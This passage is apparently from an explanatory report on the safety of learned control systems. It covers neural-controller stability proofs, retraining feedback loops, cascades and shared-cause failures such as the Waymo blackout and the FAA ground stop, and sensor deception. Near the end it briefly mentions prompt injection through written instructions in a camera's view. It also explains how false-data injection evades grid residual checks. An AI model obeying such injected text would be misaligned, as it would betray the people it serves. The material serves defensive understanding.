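The gain in the water loop is a single number, but a neural network's response to a deviation also depends on its other inputs, so its effective gain can be mild at 5°C outdoors and far too high at −12°C. The National Academies warn that reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, can find highly effective controllers that may still become unstable and cause crashes. Testing can cover only some of the possible states, so researchers look for proofs that hold for every state in a region.

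One kind of stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so we know it will end up at the bottom without calculating its path. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions. The function V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the water loop with no delay, V = x² works. Each step multiplies it by (1 − K)², which is less than 1 exactly when K is between 0 and 2.

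Delay makes V harder to find. In the table above, the stable loop with a one-step delay goes from 0.20 at step 2 to −0.76 at step 4, so x² sometimes grows. V must therefore also depend on the previous deviation, y. For gains above ¼, V = x² − xy + K·y² is suitable because each step multiplies it by the gain, K. At a gain of 0.8, V falls by 20% every step, even while the water is getting further from its target. With the two competing controllers, whose total gain is 1.2, V grows by 20% every step.

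Nobody can find such a function for a neural network by simple algebra. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V, and then use a program called a verifier to check it. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe works roughly as follows:

1. It takes a box of states around the target and searches for a counterexample, a state from which V does not fall as it should.
2. If it finds none, it encloses each curved operation in the networks between straight lines, which gives a guaranteed bound on the change in V over the whole box.
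3. If the bound is too loose to settle the matter, it cuts the box into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation, with tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor.
4. It ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer because time has run out.

A successful proof identifies part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system always returns to its target. The proof does not establish whether the system will return from states outside that part.

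Another kind of proof uses reachable sets. The tool starts with a box of possible states, computes a shape that certainly contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this from each new shape. If none of the shapes touches a dangerous region, the system is safe for the steps computed.

The excess size can accumulate. Suppose the water's deviation, x, lies between −1 and 1 degrees, the gain is 0.8, and there is no delay. The true range after one step is −0.2 to 0.2. A crude tool that bounds x and 0.8x separately, without accounting for the fact that they contain the same x, computes a range of −1.8 to 1.8. After five such steps its range is about 19 degrees either way, even though the loop settles almost at once. Better tools keep track of these connections, but they usually lose some precision wherever the system is nonlinear.

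### The size of system that the tools can verify

Proving that a neural controller is stable gets much harder as the number of variables describing the system's state increases. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that Lyapunov proofs for systems with two variables, such as a pendulum, took three or four seconds. The proof for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, took 21 hours. For a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six, the verifier ran for 58 hours and proved only that the drone would never leave a certain region once inside it, a weaker result than proving that it returns to its target. The researchers had no proof for a drone moving in all three dimensions, which has 12 variables. Over a million simulated flights ended at the target, but longer searches could often still find states that violated the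 Lyapunov condition.

Tools that compute reachable sets have verified the behavior of a 12-variable drone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems, one of which was to prove that a drone climbs to a set height and stays there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each direction. These proofs cover five seconds of flight, whereas a Lyapunov proof covers all future time, which largely explains why the drone took less work even though it is the larger system.

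None of the competition's networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Even so, no tool could verify a spacecraft docking problem with four variables, in which the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance. The simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA, one of the tools, grew until it was useless. Training also affected verification time. For a robot steering around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and about 2 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

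By these standards, a small network that controls the heat pump's water is a realistic candidate for proof, but the vision system of a driverless car is not. According to the National Academies, formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks, and it is unclear how to express "this image contains a car" in a form that a verifier could check.

For large systems made of many similar parts, researchers can prove something about each part and combine the results. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) does this for systems with up to 2,000 variables, though with polynomial functions rather than neural controllers. Proving that each part is stable alone isn't enough, because a disturbance can grow as it passes from one part to the next. If every driver in a line of cars brakes 10% harder than the driver in front, each car still settles afterwards,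 but the tenth car behind the leader brakes 2.6 times as hard as the leader.

In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a condition that rules out such growth for neural controllers. Apart from the effect of outside disturbances, each unit's V after a step must be no more than a weighted sum of its own V and its neighbours' V before the step, with weights that add up to less than 1. A disturbance then fades however many units there are. They tested the method in simulations of vehicle convoys, drone formations and small electricity networks.

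### What the proofs assume about physics, sensors and delays

A proof applies to a mathematical description of the equipment, and that description can be wrong. In one set of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network stands in for the physics of a drone to make the calculation easier, so a proof holds for the network and not necessarily for the drone. Zhou, Wu and colleagues add a safety margin for this kind of gap. They calculate it from the largest error on a grid of test points and from how sharply the real system can respond between those points, a figure they assume is known in advance.

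Another gap is outside disturbances such as wind. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* that several earlier studies assumed exact knowledge of the system and no disturbances. Their method allows disturbances up to a known size, but the guarantee is then somewhat weaker, because the system ends up near its target and may never settle on it exactly.

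Many of the proofs also assume that the controller can read the true state of the system. An engineer can include sensor error as a disturbance, and Li and colleagues show how a verifier can handle an error of limited size. But the verifier has to be given that limit. The limit for a thermometer comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, while the limit for a learned sensor comes from tests, which may have missed the rare conditions in which its errors are largest.

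The assumptions about delay matter most for the water loop. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, prove stability for linked learned controllers when messages between them are delayed by up to a known maximum. But they assume that each unit senses its own state and acts on it without delay, and the pump's slower sensor breaks that assumption. A verifier could include such a delay by treating past readings as part of the state, but that makes the problem larger. A drone with six state variables may need up to 18 if its readings are two steps old.

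*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by proving stability for delays of any length. The proof applies only to positive systems, in which quantities that start at or above zero never become negative. The water's deviation swings above and below zero, so the proof doesn't cover this loop. Zhou, Wang and Yang object that many practical systems aren't positive either.

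Even the assumption about how often the controller takes a reading can change the result. One problem in Sasaki and colleagues' competition requires a controller to bring a pendulum within a certain angle after half a second. Three tools modelled the network as taking a reading every 0.05 seconds, as the rules specified, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth modelled continuous readings and found that the same network fails. A proof therefore applies only to a network with the timing it assumes, and the pump's maker would need a new proof after changing the sensor, even if the controller's code stayed the same.

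### Feedback through training data

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes feedback of the other kind. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. An improvement to either changes what visitors click on, and so changes the data for both. A hidden loop can also connect two companies, such as investment firms whose trading models each respond to prices that the other has moved. The pump maker and the grid operator are in a similar position, because the operator bases its forecasts on consumption that the maker's updates can change.

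Economists have long thought about forecasts that change their own outcomes, an idea that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces back to work by Morgenstern in 1928. The modern theory dates from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, who called the subject performative prediction. A prediction is performative if people or machines act on it in a way that alters what it was meant to predict.

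The heat pumps give a simple case. On a 5°C evening each pump draws about 1 kilowatt, so all of them together draw 100 megawatts. Suppose the electricity retailer forecasts this load and charges more when the forecast is high, and the pumps respond by doing more of their heating earlier in the day. In megawatts,

load = 100 − b(forecast − 80),

where b is the number of megawatts by which the pumps cut their evening load for every extra megawatt in the forecast. At a forecast of 80 the price is normal and the load is 100. The retailer then retrains its model on the result, so that the next forecast equals the last load.

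| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Fourth | 95 | 100 | 115 |
| Fifth | 92.5 | 80 | 47.5 |
| Sixth | 93.75 | 100 | 148.75 |

For each value of b, the only forecast that comes true is (100 + 80b)/(1 + b) megawatts, which is 93.3 when b is 0.5 and 88 when b is 1.5. Each retraining multiplies the forecast's difference from this value by −b, so the forecasts converge only if b is below 1. This is equivalent to the water loop with no delay and a gain of 1 + b, where the gain must stay below 2. When b is 1.5, each new forecast is worse than the one before, even though the retailer's data are accurate and its model fits the latest evening perfectly.

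### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss curves upward by at least γ around its minimum, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β when the model or the data change. For the retailer, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is b, so the condition reduces to b < 1.

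*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence is slow when b is close to the limit. With b at 0.5, four retrainings reduce the error to a sixteenth. With b at 0.9, the same improvement takes about 26, which is more than two years if the retailer retrains monthly. The theorem's guarantee also requires the loss to have a single smooth minimum, which the loss of a large neural network does not normally have.

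The retailer can make the loop more stable by moving each new forecast only halfway towards the last load. With b at 1.5, each retraining then multiplies the error by −0.25, and the forecasts run 80, 90, 87.5 and quickly settle at 88. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) presents a more general method with a parameter that the user can set to make retraining converge. But the halfway rule also makes the model slower to catch up with real changes, such as a thousand new customers.

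Cautious retraining doesn't help if a small change in the forecast can make the load jump. Suppose the retailer sends out an alert whenever the forecast exceeds 85 megawatts, and the alert cuts the load from 100 to 60. A forecast of 100 triggers the alert, so the load falls to 60. After retraining, the model forecasts 60, so no alert goes out and the load returns to 100. Any forecast above 85 leads to a load of 60, and any other forecast leads to a load of 100, so no forecast can be correct. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Such jumps are common because people often act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold.

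Convergence can also hide a bad result. Suppose the retailer buys power in advance according to its forecast and sells any surplus cheaply, so that a higher forecast leads to a higher load. If each extra megawatt in the forecast adds half a megawatt to the load, successive forecasts run 80, 100, 110, 115 and approach 120 megawatts. The forecast error shrinks toward zero, so a check of the model's accuracy would show only improvement. But the pumps end up drawing 20 megawatts more than they did at the first forecast, and the model's loss function does not penalize this increase. To detect the loop, the retailer would have to raise or lower its forecast slightly on randomly chosen evenings and see whether the load changed in response.

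## Cascades, shared causes and synchronised responses

The retailer and the heat pumps disturb each other over months of retraining. Large systems can also go wrong within seconds, even if their parts do not influence one another. A hundred thousand devices that react to the same signal can do as much damage as a fault that spreads from device to device, but the two problems need different remedies.

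### How to tell the three apart

In a cascade, a disturbance spreads because each affected part disturbs the next. Suppose four cables supply a town, each carrying 8 megawatts with a limit of 10. A digger cuts one of them. Its load moves to the other three, which now carry about 10.7 megawatts each, so their protection switches them off and the town loses power. If each cable had carried 7 megawatts, the remaining three would have carried about 9.3 each and stayed on.

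A shared cause is one condition that makes several parts fail or react at the same time. If the weather company's forecast is ten degrees too warm, all 100,000 heat pumps wrongly prepare for a mild night, even though no pump has passed the error to another.

In a synchronised response, many parts take the same action at the same moment. Each part works as intended, but their combined effect causes harm. The heat pumps that pause from five until ten in the evening all start again at ten. The houses have cooled, so every compressor runs at full power, and the grid operator suddenly has to supply another 200 megawatts. The price schedule is a shared cause, but it contains no error.

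An investigator can distinguish cascades, shared causes and synchronised responses by asking what would have prevented the damage. Protecting the first cable would have saved the other three, but repairing one heat pump would not have helped the others. If each pump restarted after a random delay of up to half an hour, the load would rise by less than 7 megawatts a minute, but a random delay would not correct a bad forecast. The order of events is also a clue if the clocks used for the logs agree, because parts in a cascade fail one after another.

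The size of a cascade depends on r, the average number of further parts that each failed part causes to fail. If r is below 1, one initial failure in a large system leads to an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) failures in total. This is 2 failures if r is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If r is above 1, a cascade can continue until no parts are left to fail. A slightly heavier load could raise r from 0.9 to 0.99, so an operator who has seen only small cascades for years may still have little margin left.

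### How much protection a second detector adds

Engineers often guard against a failure by installing two of a component, but a shared cause can undo most of the benefit. Suppose each heat pump has two learned detectors for leaking refrigerant, some types of which are flammable, and each detector misses 1 leak in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same leak is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

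Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both detectors. Both then miss 5% of 1 in 1,000 leaks, which is 1 in 20,000. Coincidental double misses add less than one in a million to this. The maker would see about 50 times as many double misses as the simple multiplication predicts. In general, if p is the chance that one detector misses and β is the share of misses with a common cause,

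chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

A third detector hardly helps if the same causes affect it too. The chance that all three miss stays at about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in a billion for three independent detectors. With two detectors, halving each one's miss rate lowers the chance that both miss to about 1 in 40,000. Reducing the proportion of misses with shared causes from 5% to 1% instead lowers it to about 1 in 91,000, so the maker gains more from making the detectors more independent than from halving their miss rates.

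Two learned detectors can fail from a shared cause that is hard to find. If the maker trained both on recordings of leaks in summer, both may miss a leak at −12°C, even if separate teams designed them independently. Testing is a poor way to find such causes. If both detectors miss the same leak once in every 20,000 leaks, the maker would need about 60,000 test leaks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. In practice, the maker's engineers have to search the design for common training data, suppliers, power supplies and updates.

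### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked others.

Three days later, Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* explained what had happened. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but so many requested confirmation within a short time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. As the blackout continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

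The blackout was a shared cause, and the cars' requests for help were a synchronised response to it. A cascade followed when the waiting cars obstructed other traffic, including other Waymo cars. For a single car, stopping at a dark intersection to request help is a sensible precaution, and Waymo reports that these checks had worked in smaller outages. The company had introduced them early on and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

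Smith, a critic of Waymo, questions whether such a car deserves its usual level 4 classification, which means that it can reach a safe condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argues that level 3 may be more accurate if the car just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He adds that he and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars obstructing the road.

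Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith offered three possible explanations that he labelled as speculation: the mobile network failed, the cars rejected everything the remote assistants suggested, or Waymo managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's mention of a backlog makes a queue problem the most likely of these, but its post does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the longest wait. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how close the service had been to a backlog on ordinary days. Smith wants the company to disclose much more about such incidents.

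### How a queue of requests stops a fleet

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and its staff can answer 30 requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help every 50 minutes, so the staff receive 20 requests a minute and answer them almost at once. In a blackout, each moving car asks every 20 minutes, so requests rise to 50 a minute, 20 more than the staff can answer.

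A car that has sent a request stands still until the staff answer, and sends no more requests while it waits. If B cars are waiting, the remaining 1,000 − B send (1,000 − B)/20 requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when this rate equals the 30 cars a minute that the staff release, with 600 cars moving and 400 waiting. Each car then waits 400/30 minutes, or about 13. The backlog reaches about 160 cars after ten minutes and 380 after an hour. When the power returns, the staff need another half hour to clear it.

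| Situation | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blackout | 600 | 400 | 13 |
| Blackout, staff answer 40 a minute | 800 | 200 | 5 |
| Blackout, fleet of 500 | 500 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blackout, fleet of 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 47 |
| Blackout, cars ask every 10 minutes | 300 | 700 | 23 |

In a blackout, these staff can keep 600 cars moving, and any cars beyond that number wait in a queue. A company with 500 cars could go through several blackouts without trouble, double its fleet without changing its software or staff, and then have 400 cars stuck in the next blackout.

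The last row of the table describes what could happen if stopped cars create new obstacles, so that other cars need help more often. Blocked cars also waste the staff's time. If a third of the staff's answers go to cars that are stuck behind another car and must send another request, only 20 cars a minute get going, and in the ordinary blackout case 600 stand still instead of 400. Smith notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

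Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It is sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, the backlog disappears if cars ask less than once every 33 minutes. However, people then check fewer of the cars' decisions, and because every car receives the same update, a mistake in it would be a new shared cause of failure.

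### The Virginia data centres that left the grid together

The cars in San Francisco reacted to a power failure. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected themselves from the grid in response to a brief disturbance, although the grid still had power.

*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from the grid operator and the local utility, Dominion, presented to the operator's members, describes the sequence. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. This caused a short circuit, and protective equipment disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second. The equipment then tried several times to reconnect the line, as it does after any such fault in case the problem has cleared. Each attempt caused another short circuit.

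A short circuit makes the voltage dip in the surrounding area. Data centres monitor the voltage and switch to batteries and generators when it looks abnormal, and 2,970 megawatts of their demand disconnected from the grid in a first wave. Losing that demand made the voltage rise. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many neighbouring states, the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. The frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Operators reduced generation, and the imbalance was back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centres reconnected within half an hour, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

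These were conventional protection devices with fixed settings. Some computers in the buildings they serve may train or run AI models, but no AI component controlled the disconnection. The event is relevant to AI components because it shows what a large number of similar automatic controllers can do to a grid. The load involved was about 19 times that of the heat pumps in the invented example.

If the operator's explanation is right, the second wave was a cascade. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an area has 40 data centres, each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.2%, and each site disconnects when the voltage is 5% too high. If a fault disconnects 20 sites, the voltage rises by 4% and the other 20 stay connected. If it disconnects 26, the voltage rises by 5.2% and the remaining 14 disconnect too, so six more initial disconnections lead to 20 more in total.

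### Why the megawatt figures differ

Published figures for the event range from "more than 3 GW" to more than 4,000 megawatts, mostly because they measure different things.

| Megawatts | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| 4,069 | Sum of the two waves in Dominion's log |
| 3,869 | Fall in demand in Dominion's area, from 17,448 to 13,579 |
| 3,779 | Fall in demand across the whole PJM grid, from 99,984 to 96,205 |
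| 3,928 | Peak of the operator's measure of imbalance, which is not a measure of lost demand |

The two waves add up to 200 megawatts more than the net fall in Dominion's area. Some data centres may have returned between the waves, or other customers may have started using more power. The figure for the whole grid also includes ordinary changes in demand across a much larger region. The "approximately 3,800" that both companies use therefore fairly describes the net loss.

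Demand on the whole grid was lowest at 7:56:45, but Dominion logged the second wave at 7:57:40, almost a minute later. If both times are right, the fall of 3,779 megawatts cannot include the second wave, and the first wave must have been larger than 2,970 megawatts. A delay in Dominion's logging would explain the difference, and Dominion describes its findings as preliminary.

The same log is also consistent with another cause of the second wave. The utility's equipment made its last two attempts to reconnect the line at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, and the second wave came ten seconds after the second attempt. Some sites may have reacted to the new voltage dips caused by these attempts rather than to the high voltage, or to both.

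Repeated dips caused most of the damage in a smaller event two years earlier, so this possibility deserves attention. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event in its review *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on another 230-kilovolt line, and attempts to reconnect the line produced six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand, none of which the utility's own equipment had disconnected.

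About 1,260 MW of that load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Some data centres count dips and switch to backup power if they detect three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC gives three dips in a minute as a typical setting. The first two dips came about half a second apart, and the third came 15 seconds later. If the utility's equipment had waited more than a minute before the attempt that caused the third dip, the counters would not have reached three at that point.

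Engineers disagree about what the data centres did wrong. A PJM official calls them "too sensitive" and says they should stay connected during a fault that the grid clears normally. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an engineer who designs data-centre power systems, argues that in 2024 two protection schemes had never been coordinated with each other. "No individual setting was wrong," he writes, but the industry copied its designs from campus to campus, so the sites disconnected together. The timings from 2024 support him. Voltage had dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal, so a short switch to batteries was reasonable. The lasting loss came from counters whose designers had not allowed for the utility's reconnection attempts.

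Minimum rules on data centres staying connected during grid disturbances may arrive in 2027. Federal regulators have ordered standards for large computing loads by the end of 2026, but according to PJM the first set will not specify which disturbances a data centre must tolerate. Such requirements took effect in Texas in August 2026.

### The halt of American flights in November 2026

It is easy to blame a cascade on the most visible change before it. On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the problem at about 3:30 in the afternoon, and departures resumed at 8:15. It was the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency counted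 about 12,462 cancelled flights but warned that the halt did not directly cause all of them. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives broader figures of more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

Many people suspected a new AI tool. The FAA had extended SMART, an $875 million system for planning air traffic, nationwide on 10 November, three days before the halt. Democrats in the House of Representatives had requested an audit in October, fearing it might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

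The timing is weak evidence, because a large organisation is always changing something. If the FAA made ten notable changes to its systems every month, the chance that at least one fell in the three days before an unrelated failure would be about 63%.

SMART seems unlikely to have caused this failure, given how it is used. *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a team near Washington uses it to analyse schedules, weather and other data, then sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers for consideration. Bad recommendations could therefore delay flights, but this halt began because radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The transport secretary denied that SMART had any connection to the core radar and tracking systems, and SMART's maker also denied any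 link.

The FAA and its network contractor, L3Harris, traced the flood of messages to a router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress. Technicians first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. They returned on 13 November and had trouble again because the fibre-optic line meant for it had a flaw. A technician forced the installation through, which set off the flood on a backup copper line. The messages spread through the network and overwhelmed older equipment. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

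The best evidence for this explanation is that the network became stable when L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another recently installed router was malfunctioning. The FAA then disabled the function responsible on about 60 similar routers. None of the published accounts describes a comparable result for SMART.

The companies still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. HPE, which owns the maker of the new device, replies that the device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (quoted in Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Bedford told Congress about both a bad installation and a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements coincided. These statements could all be true. If so, the event resembles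 Perrow's system accidents, in which a routine job affects something its planners never considered.

Everyone who has spoken about the cause has an interest in the answer. The FAA introduced SMART and would not want it to be the cause. L3Harris and HPE are each trying to avoid blame, and it would have been convenient for both to blame an AI tool made by another company, but neither has. The network has also failed because of a router before. In 2009, according to Hanson, a contractor's technician misconfigured a router, which delayed 820 flights.

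The halt also involved backups that shared a cause of failure with the main lines. Controllers reported intermittent signals on their main lines and, at times, on their backup lines too. If the same flood of messages can disturb both lines, the backup adds much less protection than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest. L3Harris has not explained why the flood reached so many centres.

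### The dispute over the other outages that month

Within about a week of the flight halt, Microsoft's email, several large banks, Apple's services and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. American officials said these were not cyberattacks. Another explanation soon spread, in which AI had a less direct role: AI models were finding software flaws quickly, companies were rushing to install patches before attackers could exploit the flaws, and some patches broke the systems they were meant to protect.

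The claim became prominent through a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven patches were behind outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes the report's opening, which relies on three anonymous sources. Tangermann's headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), presents this as an admission, which three anonymous sources are not enough to establish.

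Named people have since supported parts of it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that "some of the recent outages" resulted from a deluge of patches. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that on 24 November the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent banking problems.

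Other sources question whether the outages shared a cause. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), a fact-check published before Moynihan's remarks, rates the *Washington Sun*'s main claim as misleading because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. It also says the wider idea that hurried patching caused the whole wave of outages is unproven. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, the security scholar Adam Segal writes that all the available public evidence suggests the outages were unconnected and had different technical causes.

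Failures with different technical causes can still share an earlier cause. Two banks could break their systems with unrelated patches, both rushed because AI had just exposed many flaws. Segal himself mentions that researchers using AI had recently found major bugs in PHP and Java, which thousands of businesses and governments use. When so many organisations patch the same software in the same week, their responses are synchronised.

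More patches could cause more outages, even if each patch were as good as before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 patch in 1,000 breaks something important. A bank that installs 10 patches a month has about a 1% chance of such a failure each month. At 500 a month, the chance is about 39%. The volume of patches also puts pressure on staff. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own employees on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed, according to Forlini.

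The evidence therefore has to be judged outage by outage. It is strongest for Bank of America, whose chief executive was in a position to know, although a security upgrade reflects better on the bank than an ordinary mistake would. For the NSA, the account from a senator's spokesperson conflicts with the agency's official explanation. JPMorgan's explanation also contradicts the claim, and there is good evidence that the flight halt had a different kind of cause. The banks could settle much of this by publishing when they installed each patch, when the trouble began, and whether removing the patch ended it.

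Specialists who accept that patches caused some of the outages disagree about whether anyone was at fault. One software executive told Forlini that the people who approve a patch see a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects, which he calls a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, thinks some disruption is unavoidable until companies have fixed the underlying flaws, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. A company can limit the damage by installing a patch on 1% of its machines and waiting a day before patching the rest. But those remaining machines then keep a known flaw for another day, and attackers may already have the tools to exploit it.

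## False sensor readings

An attacker can stop a heat pump from heating by warming its thermometer with a hairdryer. The pump's controller acts on the temperature it receives, so the attack can work even if the software has no flaws.

### Broken sensors, misread signals and deception

Suppose the living room is at 20°C and the controller receives a reading of 23°C. The thermometer may be broken and always read three degrees too high. It may be working properly but sitting in sunlight, so that 23°C is the temperature of the sensor but not of the room. Or someone may have caused the false reading deliberately. In all three cases, the controller receives the same number and turns down the heat.

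Each problem needs a different remedy. Replacing a damaged thermometer would fix the damage, but the new one would also read 23°C if it were in the sun. Moving it into the shade would not stop a neighbour who can alter the reading on its way to the controller.

Cameras often produce accurate signals that a model misreads. The National Academies point out that an image of a distant object in fog or poor light can be ambiguous in itself, so a better camera may not help. They suggest that a car unable to identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can. It is harder for a model to notice that an object is of an unfamiliar kind, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. A new kind of object that differs in other features may look familiar to it.

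Deliberate deception can enter at several points. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, such as a forged satellite signal. False-data injection changes a reading after the sensor has taken it. An adversarial input is a pattern or object that someone has designed so that a learned model misreads it, such as a sticker on a stop sign. (Written instructions in a camera's view can also mislead a language model, which is a form of prompt injection.)

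*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use flat mirrors against lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The mirrors made Autoware, an open-source driving system, detect objects that weren't there and miss objects that were, although every pulse that came back was the vehicle's own. A glass-fronted building could cause the same error by accident. Such cases are hard to classify because the error is an attack only if someone intended it.

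### Why an attacker defeats calculations based on chance

A second thermometer, like the second leak detector in the earlier example, adds much protection only if the two go wrong independently. An attacker who can reach both thermometers is a shared cause of error, because they can raise both readings at once. The maker therefore needs to know how much harder it is to reach the second thermometer after reaching the first. If both send their readings through the same wireless hub, it is hardly any harder.

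Attackers also choose the moment, such as the coldest night of the winter, and can test their false readings beforehand. If a check catches 99% of false readings, a random fault gets past it one time in 100, but an attacker can buy the same heat pump, try a few hundred false readings at home and use one that worked. Learned models are especially vulnerable to this kind of search. The National Academies found that the best accuracy on RobustBench, a public benchmark of deliberately altered images, was still not much above 70% in 2025.

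### Consistency checks and their limit

Grid operators have long compared their meters with one another. They have more meters than they strictly need, and the laws of electricity connect the readings, so a wrong reading usually conflicts with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way around this check. They used the simplified, linear description of a grid

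z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the measurement error. The matrix H contains the numbers that convert any state into the readings it would produce. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then subtracts the readings that this estimate predicts from the actual ones. What remains, z − Hx̂, is the residual, and a residual above a set size raises an alarm.

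Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state that the attacker wants the operator to believe in. The best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. The false readings are the ones the grid would have produced if its state really had changed by c. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't help.

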